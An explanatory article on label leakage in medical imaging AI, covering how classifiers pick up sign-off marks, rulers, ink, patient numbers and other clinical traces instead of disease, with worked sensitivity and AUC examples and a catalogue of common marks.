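# Label leakage in medical imaging AI: models that learn sign-off marks and other traces of the clinic instead of disease

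## The sign-off story and the failure it describes

Label leakage in medical imaging occurs when the scans used to train a model contain clues to the diagnosis that will be missing from new patients' scans. In a story often used to explain this, developers trained a model to detect cancer using scans with and without the disease. A doctor had signed the scans with cancer to confirm the reading, but nobody had signed the healthy ones, so the model learned to detect signatures instead of cancer.

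The story is unverified and useful only as an illustration. Its only known source is an anonymous comment on a web forum that names no paper, hospital or date, and no published study is known to match it. The comment stands under a news item of March 2026, the University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology*, which is about predicting molecular features of tumours from microscope images, not about signatures. Another comment in the thread mentions a network that could tell wine drinkers from beer drinkers by their knee X-rays. This appears to be an inexact memory of a real study, described in Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays your knees show if you drink beer*, in which the researchers asked about beer and refried beans. The sign-off story may also be a blurred memory of a real paper, or somebody may have made it up.

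The closest documented case to the sign-off story involves initials. Technologists who X-ray an arm or a hand place a small marker in the frame to show which side of the body it is, and many markers also carry the technologist's initials. Physics World's *Deep learning for disease diagnosis confounded by image labels* reports on a study of such films in which a network saw only the markers. It still separated abnormal from normal films somewhat better than chance, with an AUC of 0.638 (0.5 is chance). That signal is weak, and a sign-off would probably give a stronger one, because it comes after the reading and depends on it, while technologists add their initials before anyone has read the film.

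Other documented cases match the story more closely. Surgical ink on the skin around a mole can raise the melanoma score that a neural network gives the image, and *Label leakage through file headers* (Toufah, Saad and El Hafidi, 2026) lists the study of such ink among the field's concrete cases. *Breast Cancer Identification*, by Perlich, Melville and colleagues, recounts that the winners of a 2008 data-mining contest on early breast cancer found predictive information in the patients' identification numbers. When researchers put false handwritten notes or watermarks on images of pathology slides, the accuracy of general-purpose AI models fell almost to zero, according to Universitätsmedizin Mainz's *Forschende aus Mainz und Dresden beschreiben mögliche Schwachstelle populärer KI-Modelle* (2025).

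### How a classifier learns

A computer stores a scan as a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each point. An image classifier is a mathematical function that turns this grid into a single score, say between 0 and 1, where a high score means disease. The function contains adjustable numbers called weights, often millions of them. The weights are useless for the task at first, and training adjusts them.

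To do this, the developers need scans with a known diagnosis. The diagnosis attached to a scan in the training data is its label. (Radiographers also use "label" for the writing on a film, as in the Physics World headline.) The training program scores a scan and computes a penalty by comparing the score with the label. A common choice is −ln *p* for a diseased scan with score *p*, and −ln(1 − *p*) for a healthy one. A diseased scan that scores 0.9 thus gets a penalty of about 0.11, and one that scores 0.1 gets about 2.30. The program then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and it goes through the whole collection many times.

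The penalty depends only on the score and the label. Nothing in this procedure refers to tumours, so the network can use any feature of the grid that brings the score closer to the label. If every cancer scan in the collection has a signature and no healthy scan has one, a function that gives signed scans a score near 1 and unsigned scans a score near 0 brings the penalty close to zero. Very little error then remains to push the weights towards anything else. The network has learned to predict the label, as its developers intended, but they had assumed that only the disease could predict it.

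### Why the held-back scans do not help

A network with millions of weights can also memorise individual training scans, so its score on those scans is a poor guide to how it will perform on new patients. Developers therefore hold back part of the data, the test set, and measure the finished model on it. They usually set aside another part, the validation set, for choosing between versions of the model, so that the test set does not influence those choices.

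This works well against memorising, but the test score estimates performance only on unseen scans that were produced in the same way as the training scans. Suppose the developers in the story shuffle their collection and set aside a fifth of it as the test set. The cancer scans in the test set still carry signatures and the healthy ones do not, so a rule that the network learned from the ink in the training set works just as well on the test set. A larger test set would only make the estimate more precise. Shuffling again and repeating the experiment would not help either, because, as Toufah and colleagues point out, scores on such a dataset replicate, and the replication is uninformative about disease.

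The fault becomes visible only on scans where the mark no longer indicates the diagnosis, such as a new patient's scan that no doctor has yet read or signed.

### Measuring performance

An example with invented figures illustrates the three measures that recur in this field. Suppose a model only detects signatures, and the clinic was slightly careless, so that 95 of the 100 cancer scans in the test set are signed, as are 10 of the 100 healthy ones. The same model then classifies unsigned scans from 200 new patients.

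| Scans | Number | Flagged as cancer | Cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test set, cancer | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| Test set, healthy | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| New patients, cancer | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| New patients, healthy | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of healthy patients whom it clears. On the test set, sensitivity is 95% and specificity is 90%. The model clears all the new patients, including those with cancer, so specificity rises to 100% and sensitivity falls to zero. Both figures are necessary because the overall percentage of correct answers depends on how common the disease is. If one patient in a hundred has cancer, a model that clears everybody is right 99% of the time.

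Most classifiers give graded scores, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a scan counts as flagged. A lower threshold catches more cancers and alarms more healthy people. The AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, a plot of sensitivity against false alarms at every threshold) does away with the choice. It is the chance that a randomly chosen diseased scan scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, where a tie counts as half:

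AUC = P(*s*<sub>diseased</sub> > *s*<sub>healthy</sub>) + ½ P(*s*<sub>diseased</sub> = *s*<sub>healthy</sub>)

The signature detector gives only two scores, high for signed scans and low for unsigned ones. The test set contains 100 × 100 = 10,000 pairs of one cancer scan and one healthy scan. In 95 × 90 = 8,550 of them, only the cancer scan is signed, and the model ranks the pair correctly. In another 1,400 pairs, both scans are signed or both are unsigned. Each of these ties counts as half, which adds 700. The AUC is therefore 9,250 / 10,000, or 0.925, which many developers would be pleased with. Among the new patients, every pair is a tie, so the AUC is 0.5.

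An AUC of 0.925 shows that something in the input predicts the label, but not what it is. Toufah and colleagues use the AUC to check for leakage. They train a simple classifier on information that should have no diagnostic content, expect an AUC of about 0.50, and investigate the dataset if the figure exceeds 0.60. In one copy of a public mammography collection, the shape and size of the image file alone separated suspicious from normal mammograms at an AUC of 1.0000. The trace came from how someone had taken, exported or stored the images, rather than from any visible ink or writing.

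### Leakage, shortcuts and confounding

Three terms compete for failures of this sort, and they are worth keeping apart even though many papers do not do so.

Leakage is a fault in the data. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) restates the standard definition from Kaufman and colleagues, in which leakage brings in information about the target that would not legitimately be available at the time of prediction, and so inflates measured performance without improving real performance. In label leakage in scans, that information is about the diagnosis and enters the model's input while people collect or prepare the data. The signature fits the definition because a doctor signs after looking at the scan, and the model is supposed to work before that. File dimensions are a less obvious case. A new patient's image also has a width and a height, so in a sense the information is available.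 But the connection between width and diagnosis arose when somebody assembled the dataset, and there is no reason to expect it in another clinic.

Many writers use "leakage" more narrowly, to mean the mixing of training and test data. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI* (2026) uses the word for identical or near-identical images on both sides of the split, different images of one patient on both sides, and the use of test data to select or tune the model. It treats shortcut learning as a related but separate problem. Each problem can also hide the other. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* observes that a network that has memorised a scan doesn't need a signature to classify it. If the test contains only memorised scans, it won't reveal that the network has also learned to use signatures. A developer who has removed every duplicate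 has dealt with leakage in the narrow sense, but may still have a collection in which all the cancer scans are signed.

A shortcut, by contrast, is a feature the model relies on that predicts the label in the training data but is not the disease, and that may stop predicting the label elsewhere. *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity* attributes the formal definition to Geirhos and colleagues, who describe decision rules that work on benchmark data and fail under changed conditions. A dataset can leak without a given model taking the shortcut, so Toufah and colleagues do not treat a failed data check as a measure of how much a later model would exploit the leak. A model can also take a shortcut without leakage. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* gives patient positioning and text annotations as examples of shortcuts.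 If a hospital X-rays its sickest patients lying down, position is also visible in new patients' scans and may go on predicting illness at that hospital for years. This is hard to call leakage, but it is still a shortcut, and a model that relies on it could miss serious illness in a patient X-rayed standing up.

Confounding is the oldest of the three terms and comes from statistics. Strictly defined, a confounder is a common cause. It influences two things and so makes them associated even if neither causes the other. Suppose a hospital sends its high-risk patients to one scanner. Their risk then affects both the diagnosis and the look of the image, so the look predicts the diagnosis. Toufah and colleagues cite a hip-fracture model with a dependence of this kind. The scanner type was recoverable from the images at an AUC of 1.00, and the prediction of fractures dropped to chance once the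 test set balanced fracture risk across patient and hospital variables. The signature in the story is a consequence of the diagnosis. It neither causes the cancer nor shares a cause with it, so it is not a confounder in the strict sense. The distinction can matter in practice because one can balance a dataset across scanners, but if a clinic signs every cancer scan and no others, there are no unsigned cancers to balance with.

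The literature uses terms much more loosely than this. The X-ray study of markers uses "confounding factors" for side markers and technologists' initials, and Innovations Report's headline, *Deep learning for extremity radiographs confounded by labels*, follows that usage. Physics World attributes the same failure to "hidden stratification", a term that other researchers reserve for poor performance in a subgroup that nobody recorded. *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity* uses both "confounding" and "shortcuts" in one sentence to describe models that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays from the wrong cues. Biologists speak of batch effects when laboratory conditions, reagent lots or staff alter their measurements, and the serious case, where the batch is correlated with the outcome, is label leakage under another name. Anyone checking whether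 a mark has already misled a model has to search for all of these terms.

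## How a mark comes to predict the diagnosis

A mark is any visible trace on a scan that is not the patient's anatomy or disease, such as ink, a ruler, writing or a tube. Marks are the visible kind of acquisition artefact, a term for any feature of a scan that comes from how somebody took, handled or stored it. A mark predicts the diagnosis if it is more common on diseased scans than on healthy ones, or less common. The strength of the clue is the ratio

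P(mark | disease) / P(mark | no disease)

and a ratio of 1 means that the mark is uninformative. It is worth finding out why the ratio differs from 1, because the reason determines whether the mark will still go with the disease when the model reads a new patient's scan.

### Sign-off, with invented figures

Suppose a hospital collects 10,000 scans, of which 1,000 show cancer. Doctors have signed 980 of the cancer scans and 270 of the other 9,000, perhaps because some negative readings were difficult and a colleague confirmed them. Cancer scans are therefore about 33 times as likely to be signed as the others (0.98 / 0.03). A model that classifies scans as cancer only when they are signed has a sensitivity of 98%, a specificity of 97% and an accuracy of 97.1%. Testing it on a randomly held-out part of the collection will give similar figures.

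The hospital then runs the model on new scans before sign-off. Like the signature detector in the earlier example, it clears everybody, and if 1% of the new patients have cancer, it is correct for 99% of them. Accuracy has gone up by almost two percentage points, so a hospital that monitored only accuracy would think the model had improved.

A mark that is still on scans when the model runs causes a different problem, false alarms. Suppose technologists at a second hospital sign 30% of all scans before the model runs, regardless of what the scans show. Among 10,000 patients, 100 of whom have cancer, the model flags 30 people with cancer and 2,970 healthy people, so 99% of its alarms are false. The radiologists would probably notice this quickly, because they would see a normal scan with every false alarm. At the first hospital, nobody has a reason to recheck a scan that the model cleared,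 so a missed cancer may stay unknown until the patient has symptoms.

### Suspicion, treatment and the choice of machine

A sign-off is added after the image is read, but many marks are made earlier, because somebody already suspects disease. A dermatologist may, for example, draw a line around a worrying mole before photographing it. If dermatologists do the same with new patients, the ink will still predict melanoma and the model will still score well, but its predictions will be based partly on the doctor's suspicion.

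Hospital records give an idea of how well clinicians' suspicions predict outcomes. Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, trained neural networks on 42.9 million admissions to 973 hospitals. One network received demographic details, some facts known at admission and the first day's charges, which show what staff ordered and gave but contain no test results. It predicted death in hospital with an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.95 for a published model with the full clinical record. An order for troponin, a blood test for heart damage, is a sign of a heart attack to such a network, whatever the result. The comparison is rough, because the published model came from only two hospitals and the charges also cover treatment. Still, much of the apparent skill of such models may come from what clinicians had already worked out.

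This becomes a problem when the doctor's suspicion is wrong. As Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues point out, a doctor may order a test for a dangerous condition and rule it out after a normal result, while the model continues to rate the patient as high-risk because the test was ordered. They also cite a finding that patients with abnormal white blood cell counts were more likely to survive three years than patients with normal counts from tests that someone had been worried enough to order at unusual hours.

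Traces of treatment can also predict the diagnosis. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024), in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, give the example of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which a model can infer from the start of antibiotics. The equivalent on a chest X-ray is a drain inserted to treat a collapsed lung. A model that relies on the drain finds patients who have already been treated and may miss the untreated ones, who need help most.

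Staff can choose the X-ray machine before both the scan and the diagnosis. They often use a portable machine at the bedside for patients who are too ill to move, and its images look different from those of a fixed machine. Lasko and colleagues argue that a powerful model can learn the clinical implications of a chest X-ray coming from a particular machine. Like a patient's position, this clue can remain available when the model is in use, until the hospital buys new equipment or changes its rules about who gets a bedside X-ray. Another hospital may have different rules.

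### Cases and controls from different sources: KDD Cup 2008

Disease is rare in most clinics, so developers who need many diseased scans often collect them from another source, meaning a different hospital, department, machine, period or dataset. If one source supplies most of the diseased scans and another most of the healthy ones, any difference between the sources predicts the diagnosis, even one that nobody can see.

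The 2008 KDD Cup, an annual data-mining contest, was about the early detection of breast cancer from X-ray images, with data from Siemens Medical Solutions (Krishnapuram, 2008, *KDD Cup 2008 and the Workshop on Mining Medical Data*). The training data covered 1,712 patients, 118 of whom had cancer. Siemens software had picked out 102,294 suspicious regions in the patients' mammograms and described each by its coordinates and 117 numerical features, which the organisers did not explain. The winning team, Perlich and colleagues, found a clue in the patients' identification numbers, which fell into separate ranges with very different cancer rates.

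| Patient number | Patients | Share with cancer | With cancer (approx.) | Without cancer (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 20,000 | 254 | 36% | 91 | 163 |
| 100,000 to 500,000 | 414 | 1% | 4 | 410 |
| Above 4,000,000 | 1,044 | 1.7% | 18 | 1,026 |
| Of these, up to 4,870,000 | 21 | 86% | 18 | 3 |
| Of these, above 4,870,000 | 1,023 | 0% | 0 | 1,023 |

The winners did not publish an AUC for the patient number alone, but the table is enough to estimate one. Suppose a model ignores the mammograms and scores each patient by the cancer rate in her number range. The three main ranges give 113 × 1,599 = 180,687 pairs of one patient with cancer and one without. The model ranks 138,056 of them correctly and ties on 34,941, for an AUC of about 0.86. Splitting the highest range at 4,870,000 raises the AUC to about 0.95. These figures are approximate because the published percentages are rounded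 and yield 113 cancers instead of 118. The split also inflates the result because the winners chose it after seeing who had cancer, though they report that the pattern held in the contest's test data.

In the first of the contest's two tasks, entrants ranked suspicious regions and scored higher for finding more of the cancer patients with fewer false alarms. On the winners' own test split, adding the number range to a simple model raised this score from 0.0834 to 0.0882. They won by about the same margin, 0.0933 to 0.089.

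The second task shows the danger better. Entrants had to list as many certainly healthy patients as possible, and a single cancer patient on the list meant disqualification. The organisers had in mind a model that would spare radiologists from reading normal mammograms. Without the patient number, the winners' models typically put a cancer patient among the first 200 or so names. With the number, the first cancer patient appeared at around 1,100, and the team submitted a list of 1,020. A hospital that relied on such a list would have left those patients' mammograms unread because of how the patients were numbered.

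Perlich and colleagues guessed that the data came from different institutions, perhaps a screening service with few cancers and a treatment centre with many. The organisers later explained that they had mixed examples from different periods to include more cancers. The mammograms from those periods may also have differed, for instance in machine calibration, in which case deleting the patient numbers would not have removed the leak.

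The winners tested this by trying to predict a patient's number range from the 117 image features. They used only regions without cancer, so that a model couldn't recognise the range with the most cancers from the cancers themselves. A simple model identified the lowest range with an AUC of 0.865 and the range above 4,870,000 with an AUC of 0.75, so the features carried information about the source even in healthy tissue. The winners concluded that any reasonable model could partly infer the patient's group, and with it the cancer rate, and that all the contestants' scores were therefore probably too high, though the experiment doesn't measure by how much. A model can thus benefit from such a leak even if its developers never look at the patient number.

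### Traces of preparing the data: INFORMS 2008

Trying to hide the diagnosis can also give it away. In the same year INFORMS, a society for operations research, held a contest to find the hospital visits with a diagnosis of pneumonia. The data came in four files, and the diagnosis could appear as a code in three of them. *Part 1 submission instructions* (Street, 2008), by one of the organisers, describes how they cleaned the test files. They deleted the pneumonia codes from the hospital file and every record with such a code from the medication and condition files. They also removed a second set of diagnosis codes from the medication file. Street hoped that this would remove any "leakers".

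Removing the pneumonia code left a hospital record with no diagnosis at all if pneumonia had been the only one. Another field, SPECCOND, still showed that the record concerned a medical condition rather than, say, an accounting entry. Rosset, Perlich and colleagues (2009) found in *Medical Data Mining* that every test record with this field set to 1 and no diagnosis codes was a pneumonia case. They estimated that the leak alone gave an AUC of 0.84, slightly more than the 0.83 of the runner-up's whole model. The same team won this contest too, with an AUC of 0.88.

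The researchers had found the gap and used it deliberately, but they also reached an AUC of 0.88 without giving the model this information, probably because their software for building features from the linked files had captured it. In another experiment, they gave a simple model the number of diagnosis codes in each record. The AUC rose from 0.80 to 0.88 when they entered this number as a set of categories (no codes, one code, two codes and so on) instead of an ordinary quantity. With a quantity, the model's predicted risk could only rise or fall steadily as the number of codes increased, whereas with categories the model could assign a high risk specifically to records with no codes. A developer could easily make that change without meaning to exploit the gap, and be pleased with the higher AUC.

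If somebody covered the signatures on the cancer scans with black rectangles and left the unsigned scans alone, the rectangles would predict cancer just as well as the signatures had.

Where developers end each patient's record can have a similar effect. Lasko and colleagues describe a common design in which a sepsis patient's record runs from admission to the onset of sepsis, while other patients' records run to the end of the stay. Events that usually happen shortly before discharge, such as weaning from a ventilator, then appear mostly in the records of patients without sepsis. Even if every entry is correct, the choice of endpoint lets a model infer the diagnosis from these events.

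### Inputs must predate the decision

Rosset and colleagues define leakage by how the information gets in, through the collection, aggregation and preparation of data. Kaufman, Rosset and Perlich, in *Leakage in Data Mining*, shifted the emphasis to whether the model should have the information, which the earlier paper had also discussed, and their definition is now standard. The journal version, *Leakage in data mining* (2012), argues that earlier accounts were too narrow for some complex cases, and that researchers must state the model's goal explicitly before they can say what counts as a leak. A signature, for example, is a legitimate input for a program that sorts finished reports from unfinished ones.

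*Label leakage unmasked*, a paper on autism screening, defines leakage differently, as information derived from, or causally downstream of, the target, including treatment decisions. Signatures and chest drains fit this definition. A portable machine that staff chose because the patient was weak does not clearly fit it, although it can mislead a model just as badly.

For models that support a decision, Rosset and colleagues propose that if the model makes its prediction at time *t*, the input *x* must contain only information that existed at *t*, unchanged by later updates to the record. The outcome *y* becomes known only at some later time *t* + Δ*t*.

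The last condition matters most for scans. Suppose a technologist takes an X-ray at 9:00, the model is supposed to read it at 9:05, and a radiologist signs it at 11:00. The X-ray was taken before the model is supposed to read it, but the file in the archive is the signed version. A developer who later downloads that file and checks only the examination date will see nothing wrong. Rosset and colleagues had a similar problem in a project to predict which companies would buy IBM products. They wanted the companies' websites from before the purchase but could get only the current versions, many of which mentioned the product because the company had already bought it.

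Researchers still break the rule often. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, reviewed 100 studies that built prediction models from a widely used public database of hospital records. In 92 of them, the models predicted an outcome within the same hospital stay, and 37 of these (40.2%) used diagnosis codes that the hospital finalises only after discharge. The database's documentation explains where the codes come from. The team also trained models to predict death in hospital from the codes alone and got AUCs of 0.971 to 0.976. The codes for brain death and palliative care were among the most influential. The review covers one family of datasets and no images, so 40.2% is not an estimate for medical imaging, but the review does show how easily a developer can mistake a finished record for what was known at the time.

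The date attached to an item in a patient's record may not show when the information became available. For example, hospital staff flag conditions as "present on admission" after they have coded the diagnoses. Ramadan and colleagues therefore recommend using the time at which the record system stored each item. They also advise developers to set the moment of prediction in advance and to ask clinicians whether each input is known by then.

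Checking inputs for leakage is manageable when they are named in a list, though people still overlook things. *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for science that uses machine learning, warns that with more inputs, at least one is more likely to be illegitimate and it is harder to examine them all. It mentions a prominent model for predicting high blood pressure, which Chiavegatto Filho, De Moraes Batista and dos Santos (2021) had criticised for this fault in *Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning*. The model had done well on data from the following year, so the usual safeguard of testing on later patients had not exposed the problem. An image classifier takes in a whole grid of pixels rather than a list of named inputs, so a developer has to ask what could have changed the picture, and when.

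A model can also be of little use even if it relies only on data recorded before the diagnosis. Lasko and colleagues note that fever and a fast heartbeat may appear when sepsis is already obvious to the staff but not yet formally recorded. *A framework for understanding label leakage in machine learning for health care* (2023) argues more broadly that the common advice, which it calls the "no time machine rule", needs more nuance, and that some leakage can be appropriate, depending on how and when people will use the predictions.

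### When the source is legitimate information

Rosset and colleagues believe that their rule guarantees there is no leakage if developers implement it properly. KDD Cup 2008 is a hard test of this claim. Each mammogram was older than its diagnosis, and anything in the image that revealed the period very probably was too, so the image features look acceptable by date alone. But after the diagnoses, the organisers added patients from another period because they had cancer. The rule therefore works only if developers also apply it to the selection of patients, and ask whether a scan is in the collection because of what somebody found on it.

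The paper applies much the same criterion to the patient number. If a woman's group depended on whether she had cancer, as seems to have happened in the contest, the number is a leak. If the groups are real populations with different cancer rates, for example because they live in different regions, a model that will serve those same populations can legitimately use the number.

Knowing where an image came from can improve a prediction. Suppose 5% of patients have cancer at a clinic for women with symptoms, and 0.5% do at a screening service (the figures are invented). At both places, a shadow on the mammogram is 20 times as common in women with cancer as in women without it. Multiplying the odds of cancer by 20 gives women with the shadow a probability of about 51% at the clinic and about 9% at the screening service. A model that ignored the source would give both groups the same probability,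 which would be badly wrong for at least one of them.

Lasko and colleagues defend this use of context. A radiologist wants to know who ordered a film and why, and a pathologist asks which part of the body a sample came from. If a model can infer such things from its input, they see no reason it shouldn't use them. They also warn that removing every pattern that varies between hospitals could greatly reduce performance. But they report that models that keep these patterns can fail at other hospitals. A model that fails at a second hospital often recovers when developers add that hospital's data to the training set, but it may then do little better than chance at a third.

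Their argument is convincing for a model used only where it was trained, as long as disease rates differ among the actual patients and not just in the dataset. Even then, a pooled test score can mislead. Suppose the clinic and the screening service each contribute 10,000 women, and a model gives every woman the cancer rate of the place she attended without looking at her mammogram. Its AUC over all 20,000 women is 0.71. Within either place it is 0.5, so the model can't help a doctor there tell one patient from another.

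Rosset and colleagues find it awkward to identify a population by its range of patient numbers and would rather give the model a direct indicator of whatever causes disease rates to differ. With scans, this could mean entering the reason for referral as a separate input, which staff can read and correct. If the model instead infers the reason from the image, the radiologist may not know that the score already includes it. If she then adjusts her reading of the score because she knows the patient came with a lump, she counts the same fact twice.

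## Listing the marks that scans carry

Before training a model, developers need an inventory of the marks on their scans, including who made each one and when. Without it, they can't apply the rule that inputs must predate the decision. They can't compile the inventory from the images alone, because two clinics may make the same mark for different reasons.

### Skin photographs and the ruler story

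A dermatologist's ink around a mole may or may not predict the label, depending on which lesions the model has to tell apart. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* describes a network that separates invasive melanomas from those still confined to the top layer of the skin. The researchers kept photographs with surgical ink. Every lesion in the study needed removal, so they expected the ink to cause less trouble than it would in a mixture of moles and melanomas, but they noted that doctors might outline thick, suspicious-looking melanomas more often.

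Dermatologists also hold rulers beside lesions, and according to a popular story, a skin-cancer model learned to detect the rulers. The earliest known version seems to be an article in The Daily Beast, apparently from 2017. In it, the Stanford dermatologist Roberto Novoa says that dermatologists tended to measure only the lesions that worried them, and that his team's model, trained on about 129,000 images, was more likely to call a tumour malignant if there was a ruler in the picture. Novoa made the same point in Dermatology Times' *The artificial brain as doctor*, apparently a year later. Neither article gives the share of images with rulers or the size of the effect on the model's score.

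The Weird Universe blog post *AI and the ruler* traces the story to a slightly later source, *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions* (2018), a journal letter by Narla, Kuprel, Novoa and colleagues. In the popular version, the model detects rulers because this is easier than telling lesions apart, but Novoa said in his interviews only that a ruler made the model more likely to diagnose cancer. His team's model did about as well as 21 dermatologists on test images, and it is unknown how much rulers contributed to that.

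*Targeted Data Augmentation for bias mitigation* (2023) reports hand counts of rulers in about 4,000 images, mostly from the ISIC archive, a large public collection of skin images. Rulers appear in 29.3% of the images of malignant lesions and 21.1% of the benign ones. This fits Novoa's account, but the paper also cites earlier research in which rulers were associated with benign lesions, so the direction of the association can differ between datasets. When the researchers inserted rulers into test images, some of the models' diagnoses switched. *Skin Deep Unlearning* (2021) describes a similar test set, made by superimposing rulers on plain photographs. Winkler, Kommoss and colleagues (2021) examined whether scale bars affect a network's accuracy, but none of these experiments used the Stanford model.

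Doctors have good reason to measure worrying lesions. They commonly use 6 mm as a reference diameter for pigmented lesions, as another report in Dermatology Times explains, and they judge size better with a ruler. Rulers still appear in the data that developers use. *CAMEO* (2026) reports a bright ruler that recurs in the upper right corner of images in the widely used skin dataset HAM10000. Its heat maps, meant to show which regions influence a classifier, consistently highlight this ruler. The paper attributes this to the heat-map method's strong response to sharp edges, so the highlighting alone doesn't prove that the classifier relied on the ruler.

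Coloured patches, used as a colour reference, are even more strongly linked to the diagnosis. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, found them on 8,973 of 19,298 benign images from the ISIC archive and on none of the 2,506 malignant ones. The patches have no medical connection to harmless moles and probably came from a source that photographed mostly harmless ones. Their classifier partly relied on the patches, so it could rate a melanoma photographed beside one as less likely to be malignant.

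### Pathology slides

Pathologists look at thin slices of tissue on glass slides and write on the glass. Schüffler, Yarlagadda and colleagues (2021), in *Overcoming an annotation hurdle*, report that pathologists routinely outline cancerous regions in pen, for example to show which tissue needs molecular testing. If someone scans the slide afterwards, the outline becomes part of the image. The outline resembles a sign-off mark because the pathologist draws it after finding the cancer. It also matters whether someone added notes and dots before or after the diagnosis, because a case number may be on every slide while a note such as "check margin" is not.

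Schüffler and colleagues wanted to use the pen outlines on slides to teach models where the cancer is. On 319 slides with pen marks, their program recovered 94.3% of the annotated area, and 95.5% of the area it picked out was correct. Such a program could help with an inventory of marks, but all of these slides had pen on them, so the figures do not show how often it would mistakenly detect pen on a clean slide. A laboratory that still has the slides can sometimes wipe off the ink and scan them again. Otherwise somebody has to remove the pen from the digital image, which is harder where it covers tissue.

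### X-rays and mammograms

Technologists add side markers and their initials before anyone reads the scan, so within one department these marks should not depend on the diagnosis, but they can differ between sources. Pirazzi's *Medical AI Is Going Just Great*, a polemical web page about medical AI failures, quotes a study of COVID-19 models by DeGrave, Janizek and Lee. The side markers in the study's COVID-positive and COVID-negative datasets differed in style, and one source had arrows and other annotations that the others lacked. An arrow usually points at something a person reading the scan has already found, so it belongs in a different column of the inventory from a side marker.

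*"Shortcuts" Causing Bias in Radiology Artificial Intelligence* (Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2023) lists chest tubes and the markers of portable machines on intensive-care X-rays as features that models can use instead of disease. Cropping can remove the word "portable" from the edge of a film, but the image still looks like one taken at the bedside. A tube is harder to remove because it lies across the chest, and erasing it means inventing the lung behind it. The team should look for tubes on the films rather than rely on existing tube annotations, which contain errors.

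In mammography, technologists sometimes stick small metal markers on the breast to show the position of the nipple, a mole, a scar or a lump that the woman can feel. A marker on a mole usually has nothing to do with cancer, while one over a lump records the reason for the examination. An inventory with a single entry for "skin marker" would mix the two.

Radiologists often leave a tiny metal clip in the breast after a needle biopsy so that they can find the place again. On a later mammogram, the clip shows that a doctor once suspected cancer. Many biopsies find no cancer, though, so a clip can predict either cancer or its absence, depending on how the developers chose the healthy women.

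Older mammography collections consist of digitised films, and the images may show dust, scratches, handwriting and the edge of the film. These marks do little harm if every image comes from the same film archive. If the collection also includes newer digital images, a model can use the marks to tell the two sources apart, which helps it predict the label when disease is more common in one source than the other.

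### Measuring crosses on ultrasound

To measure a structure on ultrasound, the examiner freezes the picture and places a small cross, or caliper, at each end of the structure, and the machine calculates the distance between them. *Automatic Detection and Measurement of Renal Cysts in Ultrasound Images* reports that there are no fixed rules for where the crosses go, so examiners place them differently. When the structure is a suspected lesion, the crosses show that the examiner found something and where it is.

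*BUSClean* (2024), which presents software for cleaning breast ultrasound images, warns that a model may never learn to find lesions without the crosses that examiners use to measure them. Many papers that use BUSI, a public breast ultrasound dataset, do not mention removing images with crosses. If examiners measured only the lesions, a classifier can separate normal breasts from breasts with a lesion by detecting the crosses. The risk is smaller when a classifier separates benign from malignant lesions, because examiners may measure both.

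Christiansen, Epstein and colleagues (2021), in *Ultrasound image analysis using deep neural networks*, measured the effect of crosses on a classifier of this second kind, which judged whether ovarian tumours were malignant. About 80% of the images had crosses, in both the benign and the malignant groups. The researchers compared the model's performance on greyscale images with and without crosses from the validation and test sets.

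| Images | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| With crosses | 88.8% | 79.1% |
| Without crosses | 89.6% | 82.4% |

They found no statistically significant difference in the model's outputs and concluded that crosses did not play a significant role. This is plausible, because crosses that are equally common in both groups do not help a model tell the groups apart. The result would not apply to a dataset in which examiners had measured mostly the malignant tumours. The study also compared different images with and without crosses, and only about a fifth lacked them, so it could have missed a modest effect.

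*Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) provides more direct evidence, from models that outline organs in fetal ultrasound, using a dataset of 3,775 images. As an examiner added crosses and text to a frozen picture, the model's outlines fluctuated, although the underlying picture stayed the same. This shows that crosses can influence a network, but outlining an organ is a different task from diagnosing a disease, and crosses placed around an organ are an unusually good clue to its outline.

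### A catalogue of common marks

The table lists when each mark is usually added and the error to expect if a model relies on it. In a particular dataset, the error can go the other way, as the ruler counts show.

| Mark | Before or after suspicion | Likely direction of error | Visible to a person | Removable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ink on skin | After | False alarms with ink, misses without | Yes | Partly, if it does not cover the lesion |
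| Ruler | Usually after | False alarms with a ruler, misses without | Yes | Often, by cropping or filling in |
| Colour patch | Usually before | Misses with a patch | Yes | Often, by filling in |
| Pen outline or note on a slide | Outline after; note varies | False alarms with pen, misses without | Yes | By wiping the glass; harder in the file |
| Side marker, initials | Before | Either, depending on the source | Yes | Usually |
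| Arrow on an X-ray | After | Misses without an arrow | Yes | Only if an unmarked copy exists or by filling in |
| Chest tube | After | Misses in untreated patients | Usually | No |
| "Portable" on an X-ray | After staff judge the patient too ill to move | False alarms at the bedside, misses elsewhere | Yes | The word, but not the look of the image |
| Skin marker on a breast | Before for a mole, after for a lump | False alarms over harmless lumps | Yes | Not cleanly |
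| Biopsy clip | After | Either, depending on the healthy group | Yes | Not cleanly |
| Traces of digitised film | Unrelated | Either, depending on the source | Partly | No |
| Measuring crosses | Usually after | False alarms with crosses, misses without | Yes | If an unmarked copy exists, or by filling in |

"Removable" means only that someone can take the mark away. The removal may leave a new trace, like the black rectangles over the signatures.

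### Taking the inventory

The team should begin by talking to the staff who produced the scans. For each diagnosis and each source, it traces a typical scan from the referral to the file used for training. At each step, it asks who handled the scan, what they added, and whether they would have added the same thing for any patient. Someone who exported the data should take part, because the clinical staff may not know what happened to the files afterwards.

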